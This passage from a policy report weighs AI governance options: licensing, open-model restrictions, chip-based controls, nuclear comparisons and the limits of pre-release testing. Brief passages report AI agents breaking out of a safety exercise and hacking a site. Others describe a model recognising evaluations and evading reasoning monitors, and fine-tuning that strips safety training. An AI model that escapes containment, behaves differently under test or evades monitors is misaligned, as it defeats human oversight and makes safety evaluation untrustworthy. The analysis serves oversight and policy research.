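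But slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits, and rely instead on defenders having the same tools as attackers. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better. Defenders fared worse on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan expected better flaw-finding to favour defenders. By May 2026 they thought that AI might shift the balance back towards attackers, and that hospitals and power grids were at real risk.

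Their claim that risk comes mainly from deployment has held up less well this year. In the 2025 essay they argued that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so a badly behaved one would fail early. But the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an exercise inside OpenAI. No hospital or bank had adopted them, so regulators in those sectors had no reason to examine them. Sector-specific laws don't cover the laboratory itself, which seems the best argument for adding rules on development.

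AI that speeds up AI research is a related problem, because developers can adopt their own tools overnight. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the possibility seriously in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organisation to study it. They see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers and its progress on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. But this early evidence comes from two case studies, and an agent can speed up a laboratory without writing a publishable paper. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research.

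Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that society will change more slowly, because people and organisations are slow to change, and that resilience "must become central". But organisations may also be slow to defend themselves. A hospital that takes five years to adopt a diagnostic tool may take as long to replace its insecure computers.

### The rules Narayanan and Kapoor would accept

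Narayanan and Kapoor support regulation, including transparency rules for developers, incident reporting, audits, whistleblower protections and legal safeguards for outside researchers. These measures cover most of what California's law requires. Both prefer several regulators, perhaps competing with one another, to a single AI agency. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure but a weak way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. They think voluntary testing before release could also be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to prepare.

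Supporters of control can build on that last concession. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so restricting releases can delay public access to new capabilities by only a few months. That is enough time to patch a lot of software, but not to develop and stockpile a vaccine. A short delay therefore works best alongside a resilience programme. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the US government has done little about resilience, which needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a restriction on releases needs only a handful of companies to comply. Some of their own proposals are also controls, such as compulsory DNA screening, which would restrict laboratory suppliers instead of AI developers.

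The disagreement is deepest over open models. Publishing weights spreads power and helps defenders, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that doing so would make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They do not think compromise will work, because the policy that reduces one danger increases the other. They recommend cautiously encouraging open models and being ready to change the policy. Supporters of a ban would answer that developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

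Some people reject the comparison with electricity without wanting more control. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that it is deeply wrong to see AI as merely a new tool, but suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway, because Western countries cannot risk slowing their defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

### Grossi's doubts about global control

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, spoke against global control of AI in July 2026 rather than recommending his agency as a model for it. "I am not a great supporter of what some call AI governance", he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, which reported his remarks in *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) ("Grossi comes out against global control of artificial intelligence"). He said algorithms were so complex that it was almost impossible to cover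 what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put all this in one bag and pretend to govern it.

The headline goes further than Grossi did. He wanted a practical approach based on some common criteria, and thought it very important to work with the leading companies to get certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. He said he was generally optimistic about AI. A day later, in RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026), he said he would use AI in office, but that a human must make the final decision. This could be one of the common criteria, although he did not present it as one.

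Grossi's opinion carries weight because he knows how much work inspection takes, even when inspectors are looking for a metal. But he is also running for UN secretary-general, and came second in a recent Security Council straw poll, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026). Any of the five permanent members, including the US and China, can veto him, so he has little to gain from proposing inspectors for American or Chinese AI companies, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

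Supporters of an agency can answer the point about complexity by citing the IAEA. It counts certain materials at certain plants and ignores nearly everything else in nuclear physics. An AI agency could likewise ignore most algorithms and watch only the largest training runs. Gomes quotes a study by Sastry and others that describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that an outsider can find it, deny it to someone and measure it. Inspectors could work from a list of large data centres without understanding every program in Russia, China and the United States.

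Grossi's other point, that the work is spread across rival powers, is harder to answer, but it also counts against his own proposal. An international body could not get enforceable guarantees from Chinese or American companies without their governments' consent. The IAEA deals with Rosatom under an agreement with the Russian state, which owns the company. Guarantees without such backing would be voluntary promises, like those made at the Seoul summit. His approach would suit a standards body with regular access to companies. Governments could set up such a body soon and strengthen it later.

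### The cost of delay

Other critics think restriction is feasible but harmful. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said the administration was considering letting developers release advanced models only after they had "proven" them safe, "just like an FDA drug". Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who favour light regulation of technology, responded in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* by describing cases in which the FDA had failed people. The agency approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it. By their account, it did not approve the drug for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They cite estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

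Thierer and Chilson attribute the FDA's delays in approving drugs to its officials' incentives. If the agency approves a drug that kills people, newspapers and Congress will find out who signed the approval. If it delays a drug that would have saved people, nobody blames it for the deaths, which form an "invisible graveyard". An AI regulator would face the same incentives, and AI has far more uses than any drug. Delaying one model could hold back medical diagnosis, fraud detection and software security at the same time. Like other critics of licensing, Thierer and Chilson also expect it to favour large companies.

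They also make a constitutional argument. American law is especially hostile to "prior restraint", in which the government stops speech before anyone hears it, and they think government approval of systems that produce text closely resembles it. The Cato Institute raised a similar worry about the events of 2026.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They compare the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model stays in use, but most of those years are spent on research and trials, not on the FDA's review. The agency's caution also kept thalidomide off the American market. The agency can learn from its mistakes too, as it did after the AIDS protests of 1988, which Thierer and Chilson cite, when it created faster routes for drugs against deadly diseases. An AI regulator could have a similar fast route from the start.

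Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on a comparison:

p × H > B × t

A review that delays an AI system is worth the wait if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the benefits lost during the delay. Suppose a month's delay causes 1,000 deaths because better medical advice arrives late. If the review has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping a disaster that would kill 2 million people, it saves 2,000 lives on average and is worth the wait. If the chance is one in 10,000, it saves only 200 on average and is not worth it. Thierer and Chilson want regulators to count the lost benefits this way. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can, because there is no record of similar events from which to estimate the probability, and the benefits are just as uncertain.

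The two groups of sceptics also undermine each other's arguments. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations need years to make good use of a new model, a review of several weeks would cost the economy very little. Thierer and Chilson's argument is much stronger against reviews as long as drug trials.

They accept voluntary testing, technical standards, information sharing and rapid action against specific threats. They also think it reasonable to give security experts powerful models before everyone else. This is close to what Executive Order 14409 described, though the government's later treatment of Anthropic made the voluntary part hard to believe.

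### Open models and the countries without chips

Restrictions on open models would do the most harm to countries with few AI chips of their own. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud computing centres in only 39 countries, and AI chips in the centres of only 30 of those. China and the United States had 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world together had 52. A country without these chips can still download an open model, run a smaller version on ordinary servers and adapt it to its own language and laws. If governments banned open models, such a country would have to send its citizens' data to a foreign company or do without AI.

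Open models also let outsiders study AI without the developer's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have the access that safety research needs. A supporter of control could reply that the law can require access, as Amodei proposes for evaluators. But an evaluator who needs approval from a company or government is less independent than a researcher who can download the weights and publish the findings.

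Gomes mainly argues that restriction moves the risk to places where nobody is watching. People who cannot get an open model legally may use smuggled chips, hidden software or a provider in a country with weaker rules. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both examples show that people evade rules, but they concern chip exports and office policies, so they are only indirect evidence of what a ban on publishing weights would do. They also do not show that more people evaded the rules than obeyed them.

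Keeping weights private also gives less protection than many people assume. Researchers removed the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with as few as ten examples and at a cost of less than 20 cents, using the customisation service that OpenAI sold. Gomes concludes that restricting open models leaves the underlying weakness in place. This is true, but only the owner of a closed model can respond by closing the service or cancelling the customer's account.

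### Gomes's alternative

Gomes would regulate open models through the chips that run them. A proposal called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) would seal each new AI chip in a tamper-proof case, along with a second processor that checks whether the chip's owner is following agreed rules. The second processor could confirm, without revealing the model or the data, that a developer had trained a model with less than a certain amount of compute.

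Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

1. Chips would create a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models would run only on approved installations, and owners could not make unauthorised copies.
3. Chips would report regularly that they were following the rules. If one failed to report, it would lose some of its abilities but would not shut down at once.

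An international body like the IAEA would review the records, investigate suspicious patterns and refer serious violations to governments. Regional authorities, for example under the African Union or Mercosur, would do much of the checking so that rich countries did not control all of it. Companies that distribute open models commercially would be liable for harm they could have foreseen.

The plan's second rule would forbid people to copy the most capable models freely, and free copying is most of what makes a model open. The first rule would not catch someone who strips the safety training from a smaller model. Gomes himself stresses that this takes almost no computing power, so a person could do it on an old computer without a special processor. The scheme could therefore govern large developers reasonably well while doing little about the misuse that most worries opponents of open models.

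Gomes acknowledges other limits. Existing chips will stay in use for years, a few companies dominate the manufacture of new ones, and a government could use the controls to shut down computing it disliked. To prevent such abuse, Gomes would require several parties to approve any shutdown, have the rules expire unless renewed, and give civil society groups seats on the oversight body. Gomes offers the system as a way to keep models open, but chip makers and governments would have to accept a much more intrusive system than any created by the American AI laws of 2026.

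## How alike AI and the earlier technologies are

Gomes wants a body like the IAEA to review the records that AI chips would keep, while Grossi, who runs the IAEA, doubts that anyone can govern AI globally. They disagree partly about how closely AI resembles uranium. Analysts have also compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison with nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed.

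People can use the history of nuclear weapons to argue for a race to develop AI as well as for an inspectorate. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed how scholars have used the comparison between AI and nuclear technology in 43 English-language works. Hatz found them by searching academic databases, preprints and the web for works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "Atoms for Peace", and then following up their references. Each work had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear technology or its history. Hatz excluded works that did not examine a nuclear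 case or theory closely enough, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI.

These rules favour papers that find the comparison useful, because someone who thinks nuclear history has little to teach is unlikely to study a nuclear case in depth and base recommendations on it. The review can therefore show what researchers have learned from the comparison, but not how many consider it useless.

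Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

1. The early years of a transformative technology. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, and found that he had limited or ambiguous success.
2. International security. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter a rival from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening its AI infrastructure.
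3. International institutions and agreements. The IAEA is a frequent model here, though most of the analyses also stress its limits.
4. Domestic safety regulation. These works borrow from reactor licensing, nuclear liability and accident reporting, and Hatz finds them quite optimistic.

The works broadly agree that AI and nuclear technology both came out of scientific breakthroughs, serve peaceful and military purposes, matter to the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. They also agree on the main differences: AI is intangible, changes faster, comes mostly from private companies and is harder to monitor. There is also no shared view of AI's dangers like the one of nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima.

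Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful without providing a template. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid approaches that failed or would not suit AI, and makes bold proposals respectable because serious people once considered similar ones.

Most of the critics were attacking a particular proposal, an "IAEA for AI", and Hatz concedes much of their point by agreeing that the differences make direct copying inappropriate. The defence still makes a good case for studying nuclear history, but this is a much smaller claim than that AI needs such an agency.

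Even the more modest uses of these comparisons require AI to resemble the earlier technology in the relevant respects. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if today's rivals would object to a similar plan for similar reasons. Deterrence works only if a government can tell what its rival is doing. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda recalls that American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. Analysts still disagreed about whether the particles came from a test, and President Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A breakthrough inside a data centre would release no such particles, so a state that relied on "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" might learn of it too late.

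The nuclear comparison also covers two kinds of checking. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), points out that writers on AI often mix them up. IAEA inspectors check that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Under arms control treaties, rival states check each other's weapons. An agency that looked for secret training runs in countries without frontier developers would resemble the IAEA, but a limit agreed between the United States and China would be closer to arms control.

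Even a close likeness between AI and an earlier technology would not settle which institution to build. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that states adopted the nuclear controls they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The IAEA's design reflects the bargains states made at the time as well as the properties of uranium.

### Afina and Lewis against the nuclear model

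Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London institute Chatham House, that the IAEA succeeded because nuclear technology has features that AI lacks. Some of their premises have held up better than others since they wrote in June 2023.

The first difference is that nuclear weapons posed a known, quantifiable danger, while there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. There is now evidence that AI has dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Mythos model is so good at hacking that it changed Amodei's mind about binding rules, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety exercise in July 2026. Neither shows that AI could end humanity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, cautions that experts differ widely on how likely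 AI is to escape human control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*.

The premise therefore still holds for extinction, but no longer for serious harm. Afina and Lewis also overstate how certain the nuclear danger is. They write that fewer than 100 weapons could make the planet uninhabitable for humans, but climate models of a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs predict widespread famine instead.

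Afina and Lewis's second premise is that bombs need special materials, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces, while AI is "essentially software-based". They knew that training could require supercomputers, but gave more weight to how widely people use the result. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), like Belfield, stresses that training is a physical process. Afina and Lewis's premise is now out of date for the largest training runs, but it is still right about finished models. It may also become somewhat stronger again, because developers can now give a model new abilities by letting it compute for longer when it answers, without a new training run.

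Afina and Lewis were right that open-source AI would make containment harder, but later events have weakened their account of the IAEA. They called its safeguards "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq, and credited it with helping to prevent proliferation "thus far in Iran". In June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes decades of arms control agreements as having collapsed. This gives states another reason not to copy the nuclear model, besides the one Afina and Lewis gave.

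They suggested a regulator like the FDA, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. But the breadth they themselves pointed out also makes drug trials hard to copy. Their idea of an international body like the IPCC has had more success. The countries that met at the Bletchley summit in 2023 commissioned the safety report, 29 nations named advisers to it, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel. Governments could do this without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because such a body exists to study that question.

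### Seven properties

Each tool of control relies on only some properties of a technology, so comparing AI with nuclear weapons property by property is more useful than comparing them as a whole, as both sides usually do. The entries in the table are rough and describe the typical case.

| Property | Nuclear material | Pathogens | Toxic chemicals | Medicines | Aircraft | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
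| Scarce physical input | Yes: enriched uranium or plutonium | No: a small sample will grow | Partly: some key ingredients | Rarely | Partly: few firms make large engines | Advanced chips for training; far fewer to run a finished model |
| Ease of copying | Very hard | Easy with a sample and training | Moderate: many recipes are public | Moderate for most pills | Very hard | Trivial once someone has the weights |
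| Main developers | States, later power companies too | Public and private laboratories | Companies | Companies | Companies | Companies |
| Breadth of use | Narrow | Research and vaccines | Very wide in industry | A few illnesses each | Transport and war | Most of the economy |
| Speed of change | Decades | Years | Decades | About a decade per drug | Decades per design | Months |
| Visibility of harm | Obvious for a bomb, slow for radiation | Delayed; an attack can look natural | Usually immediate | Often hidden among ordinary illness | Immediate | Obvious for a failed network, hidden for manipulation |
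| Agreement about the danger | High | High for weapons, disputed for research | High for weapons | High | High | Low |

Material accounting and export controls depend on a scarce physical input, and this is where AI training most resembles nuclear material. But Panda warns that "fissile material is not compute". Physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA could define a significant quantity in advance. Nobody can derive a dangerous quantity of compute this way, because data, training methods and model design also matter. Counting chips could support an export control better than a judgement that a particular model is safe.

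Model weights are easy to copy, which makes them harder to recall than airliners. A regulator can order a recall only if it can find the copies, and weights spread more like a pathogen. Pathogens can also be copied from published information. In 2002 scientists in New York State built a live poliovirus from mail-order DNA, following a published genetic sequence. Governments control pathogens partly by guarding the places that hold them. American laboratories that keep anthrax or Ebola must register with the government, and the FBI checks their staff before they get access. Similar rules would suit companies that keep their weights private, but would not control weights already published.

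**Private or state developers.** A treaty binds governments, so it works most directly when governments do the dangerous work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' report, the Manhattan Project cost under $50 billion, while current investment in AI data centres, led by companies, is over $400 billion. Licensing and liability suit companies better because both apply to them directly. A treaty can still bind companies indirectly, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by requiring each member to pass laws that bind its own chemical industry. An AI treaty would need to do the same. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

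Prohibition is easiest when a technology has few peaceful uses, as with nerve gas. AI has many, so states that banned it would give up a source of national power as well as a weapon. OpenAI argues in a paper on international security that general-purpose advances and economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

A technology with many uses is also harder to inspect. Daley draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missiles in fixed silos with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places AI between the two. A large training cluster is easy to see, but it may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency at the same time.

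Technical changes can make a technology easier to control. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos and looked different from space rockets, which made limits easier to negotiate. For the same reason, Hickey, whose work Hatz reviews, wants developers to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart.

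Detailed certification is meant for designs that stay much the same for years, whereas AI developers release new versions within months. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967, so its reviewers could concentrate on what had changed. An AI regulator might want a similar shortcut, but the two 737 MAX crashes show the danger of such shortcuts. Standards for a developer's testing and security would last longer than a certificate for each model.

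**Visibility of harm.** Crash investigation works because everyone knows when an aircraft has crashed, but medicines often do harm that looks like ordinary illness. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it than among those taking a placebo. AI needs both investigations of incidents and comparisons like the Vioxx trial. Investigators can reconstruct an escape like the one at OpenAI from the company's records, but only a comparison of users with non-users could show whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier.

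Much of AI's harm may never come as a single event. Panda thinks there may be no "Hiroshima moment", and *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, compares AI's dangers to nuclear winter rather than to the immediate effects of a nuclear attack. Politicians who wait for an unmistakable disaster before acting could wait a long time while the damage builds up.

Treaties and bans need more agreement about the danger than the other tools do. There is less agreement about the danger of AI than about that of any other technology in the table, which is a strong reason not to copy the NPT now. A national licence requires agreement only within one country, and a scientific panel can begin without any. But agreement about a danger does not always lead to agreement about the remedy. In 1946, American and Soviet diplomats both understood what the bomb could do, yet they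 could not agree on how to control it.

### Different comparisons for one model

The best comparison changes as a model moves from training to use. During training, the data centre resembles an enrichment plant, and outsiders can look for the building and its power supply. The finished weights are more like a dangerous pathogen in a freezer, so suitable controls are secure storage and checks on staff. When a company sells access over the internet, the model is closer to a medicine or an airliner, since a regulator can require approval first and order the company to withdraw the product later. If the company publishes the weights, they are more like the published genetic sequence of poliovirus, which is available to anyone and can't be withdrawn.

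Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay which argues that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to such a public release. This is a good reason not to rely on nuclear safeguards after publication, but large data centres can still be worth inspecting before it, just as a laboratory is worth guarding even though an escaped virus is hard to recall.

Theft can move a model from one stage to another within hours. Stolen uranium is still scarce and radioactive, so inspectors can keep looking for it with the same instruments. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, and the developer may not notice the theft. A licence or an inventory of the developer's chips would not control the copy, so a regime that relied on either would also need strict security rules for the weights.

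## Whether danger can be measured before release

A regulator can refuse to license a drug because a trial found liver damage in some patients. It would need a comparable finding to refuse a frontier model, and a ban or threshold must separate dangerous systems from the rest. AI developers already run many tests, and a test that a model fails can be good evidence, since a model that breaks into a network during an exercise can probably do so elsewhere. Learning anything from a test that the model passes is much harder.

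### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, examined what a drug-style regulator depends on and whether those conditions hold for frontier AI. Approval regulation, their term for this kind of licensing, combines compulsory tests with a veto, and the two strengthen each other. Companies follow the regulator's rules for trials because they cannot sell the drug otherwise, and they test more than they would by choice because the regulator usually wants more proof than they do. Most of a drug company's profit comes from its newest products, so it also has a reason to keep a good reputation with the agency that will judge the next one.

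Several conditions make it possible to measure a medicine's danger before release. The molecule sold in pharmacies is the same as the one tested in trials, so results from thousands of patients can be combined. The regulator knows which companies are developing drugs and when they run trials. Researchers also know most of what can go wrong. For example, they have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how likely it is. Unapproved medicines are also hard to sell on a large scale, because doctors will not prescribe them and insurers will not cover them.

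### Where frontier AI fits badly

An AI model can change after the regulator has tested it. A customer can train it further on new data or connect it to other software, and either step can make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell find no clear rule for when the result counts as a new product. If the modified model keeps the original approval, that approval covers a system nobody has tested. If it needs a new one, the regulator could face thousands of applications, many from companies that know much less about the model than its developer does. The changes also make it hard to pool evidence, because regulators may learn little about one version from an incident with another.

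Unknown kinds of harm are a bigger problem. The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but not their odds. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can even list all the possible events for AI. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers mostly look for problems they have already imagined. Regulators made this mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell want worst-case scenarios to include how people would respond, and they do not conclude that a regulator should act on the worst scenario anyone can invent.

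Unlike a bad drug, which mostly harms the people who take it, a dangerous model can harm people who have never used it, including people in other countries. Strict approval in one country therefore gives its citizens limited protection, and Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines.

They see two main obstacles: rules on testing and development are hard to enforce, and there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. The first looks easier to overcome, since frontier developers are few and their data centres are large. Better enforcement would not help much with the second, because even a regulator that could make every company run a test would need to know which test predicts a catastrophe.

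### What they would keep

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI later. American drug law began in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products from sale. The power to block drugs before sale came decades later, once pharmacologists and statisticians had learned how to run informative trials. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reporting, while researchers improve the tests.

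Drug regulators now approve many medicines on "surrogate endpoints", such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. An AI regulator could look for similar early signs of danger. Researchers can follow patients to check whether shrinking tumours go with longer lives, but there is no series of AI catastrophes to check a warning sign against. Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning by experience could fail for the most severe risks, because the first disaster might be hard to recover from.

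The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, brought together experts on AI and the FDA and reached a related conclusion, that the drug model suits applications better than the base models underneath them. A regulator can check whether a program that reads chest X-rays finds tumours, and compare its results with radiologists'. To approve the base model in the same way, the regulator would have to identify every possible harm in advance. The institute's memo suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may suit base models better. It also recommends that developers document their base models, so that whoever tests an application knows what it runs on.

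This division would work well for hospitals and banks. It does less to address the dangers that worry supporters of licensing most, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use a general chatbot instead of an approved application.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the regulator does know which failure to look for, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. It runs n tests and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator can rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time:

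(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an AI model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. A chatbot that met that limit and answered 10 million medical questions a day could still give dangerous advice almost 100 times a day.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, and tests of AI usually are not. A trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training may work with thousands of different requests, and testers who have not thought of the trick will miss all of those failures. Suppose the 300,000 tests are 300 questions, each in 1,000 slightly different wordings, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a question. The regulator then has only 300 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1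 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

The tests must also represent real use. Testers can imitate ordinary users fairly well, but attackers search for inputs that make the model fail. Even if failures were random and occurred on average once in 100,000 attempts, an attacker who automated 100,000 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one. Users will also find uses for the model that nobody thought of during testing.

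As with AI models, engineers could not prove a reactor design safe by counting trials without an accident. To show that a design damages its core less than once in 10,000 years, they would need 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, more than all the world's power reactors have run so far. They instead estimate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts, which nobody can yet do for an AI model.

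For sabotage, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies the kind of attackers a nuclear plant must be able to repel, rather than relying on probabilities, and then tests the guards with mock attacks. An AI regulator could do something similar by fixing the skills, budget and time of a team of testers and requiring the model's safeguards to hold against them. A pass would show only that the safeguards hold against attackers no stronger than the testers, but the regulator could check that result.

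### A trial with 153 novices

Frontier models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, which has raised fears that they could help a beginner make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this concern in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

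Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and used a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

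The result is reassuring, but the evidence is weak. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because models and users' skills are both improving. The trial shows most clearly that written tests can make a model look more useful to a beginner than it is.

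A regulator could require a trial like this before release and get a much better measurement than from any exam. However, the trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, by which time the developers had released newer models. A trial of this length would be better suited to checking periodically what AI in general can do for beginners than to deciding whether each model should be released.

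### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that its behaviour is being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model, described more signs that it could detect when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Recognising a test does not prove deception, since a model can do so and still behave as it would anywhere else. But it undermines the assumption that tests are representative, and running another 300,000 tests of the same kind would not solve that problem.

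Car regulators have also dealt with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and the EU now requires road tests as well as laboratory ones. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers designed to detect tests, an AI model may learn to recognise them without anyone intending it.

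The closest equivalent to a road test for AI would be to give a model copies of real requests, or to inspect samples of its work after release. The model would find it harder to tell copied requests from ordinary use, but testers would need access to private conversations. Inspecting samples after release requires no staged test, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

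### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

If nobody can test for every dangerous ability, developers could limit general capability instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes a way to measure it. He argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, so the key to tracking progress is how well the model predicts that data.

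Perplexity measures that quality. A model reads a text in small pieces, called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has N tokens, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on that text is 4. This means its average uncertainty per token was the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 in this example.

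OpenAI's test uses internal code that the company keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss on this code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

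Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors of a model's reasoning. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not say in the essay where the first limit should be. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

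On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

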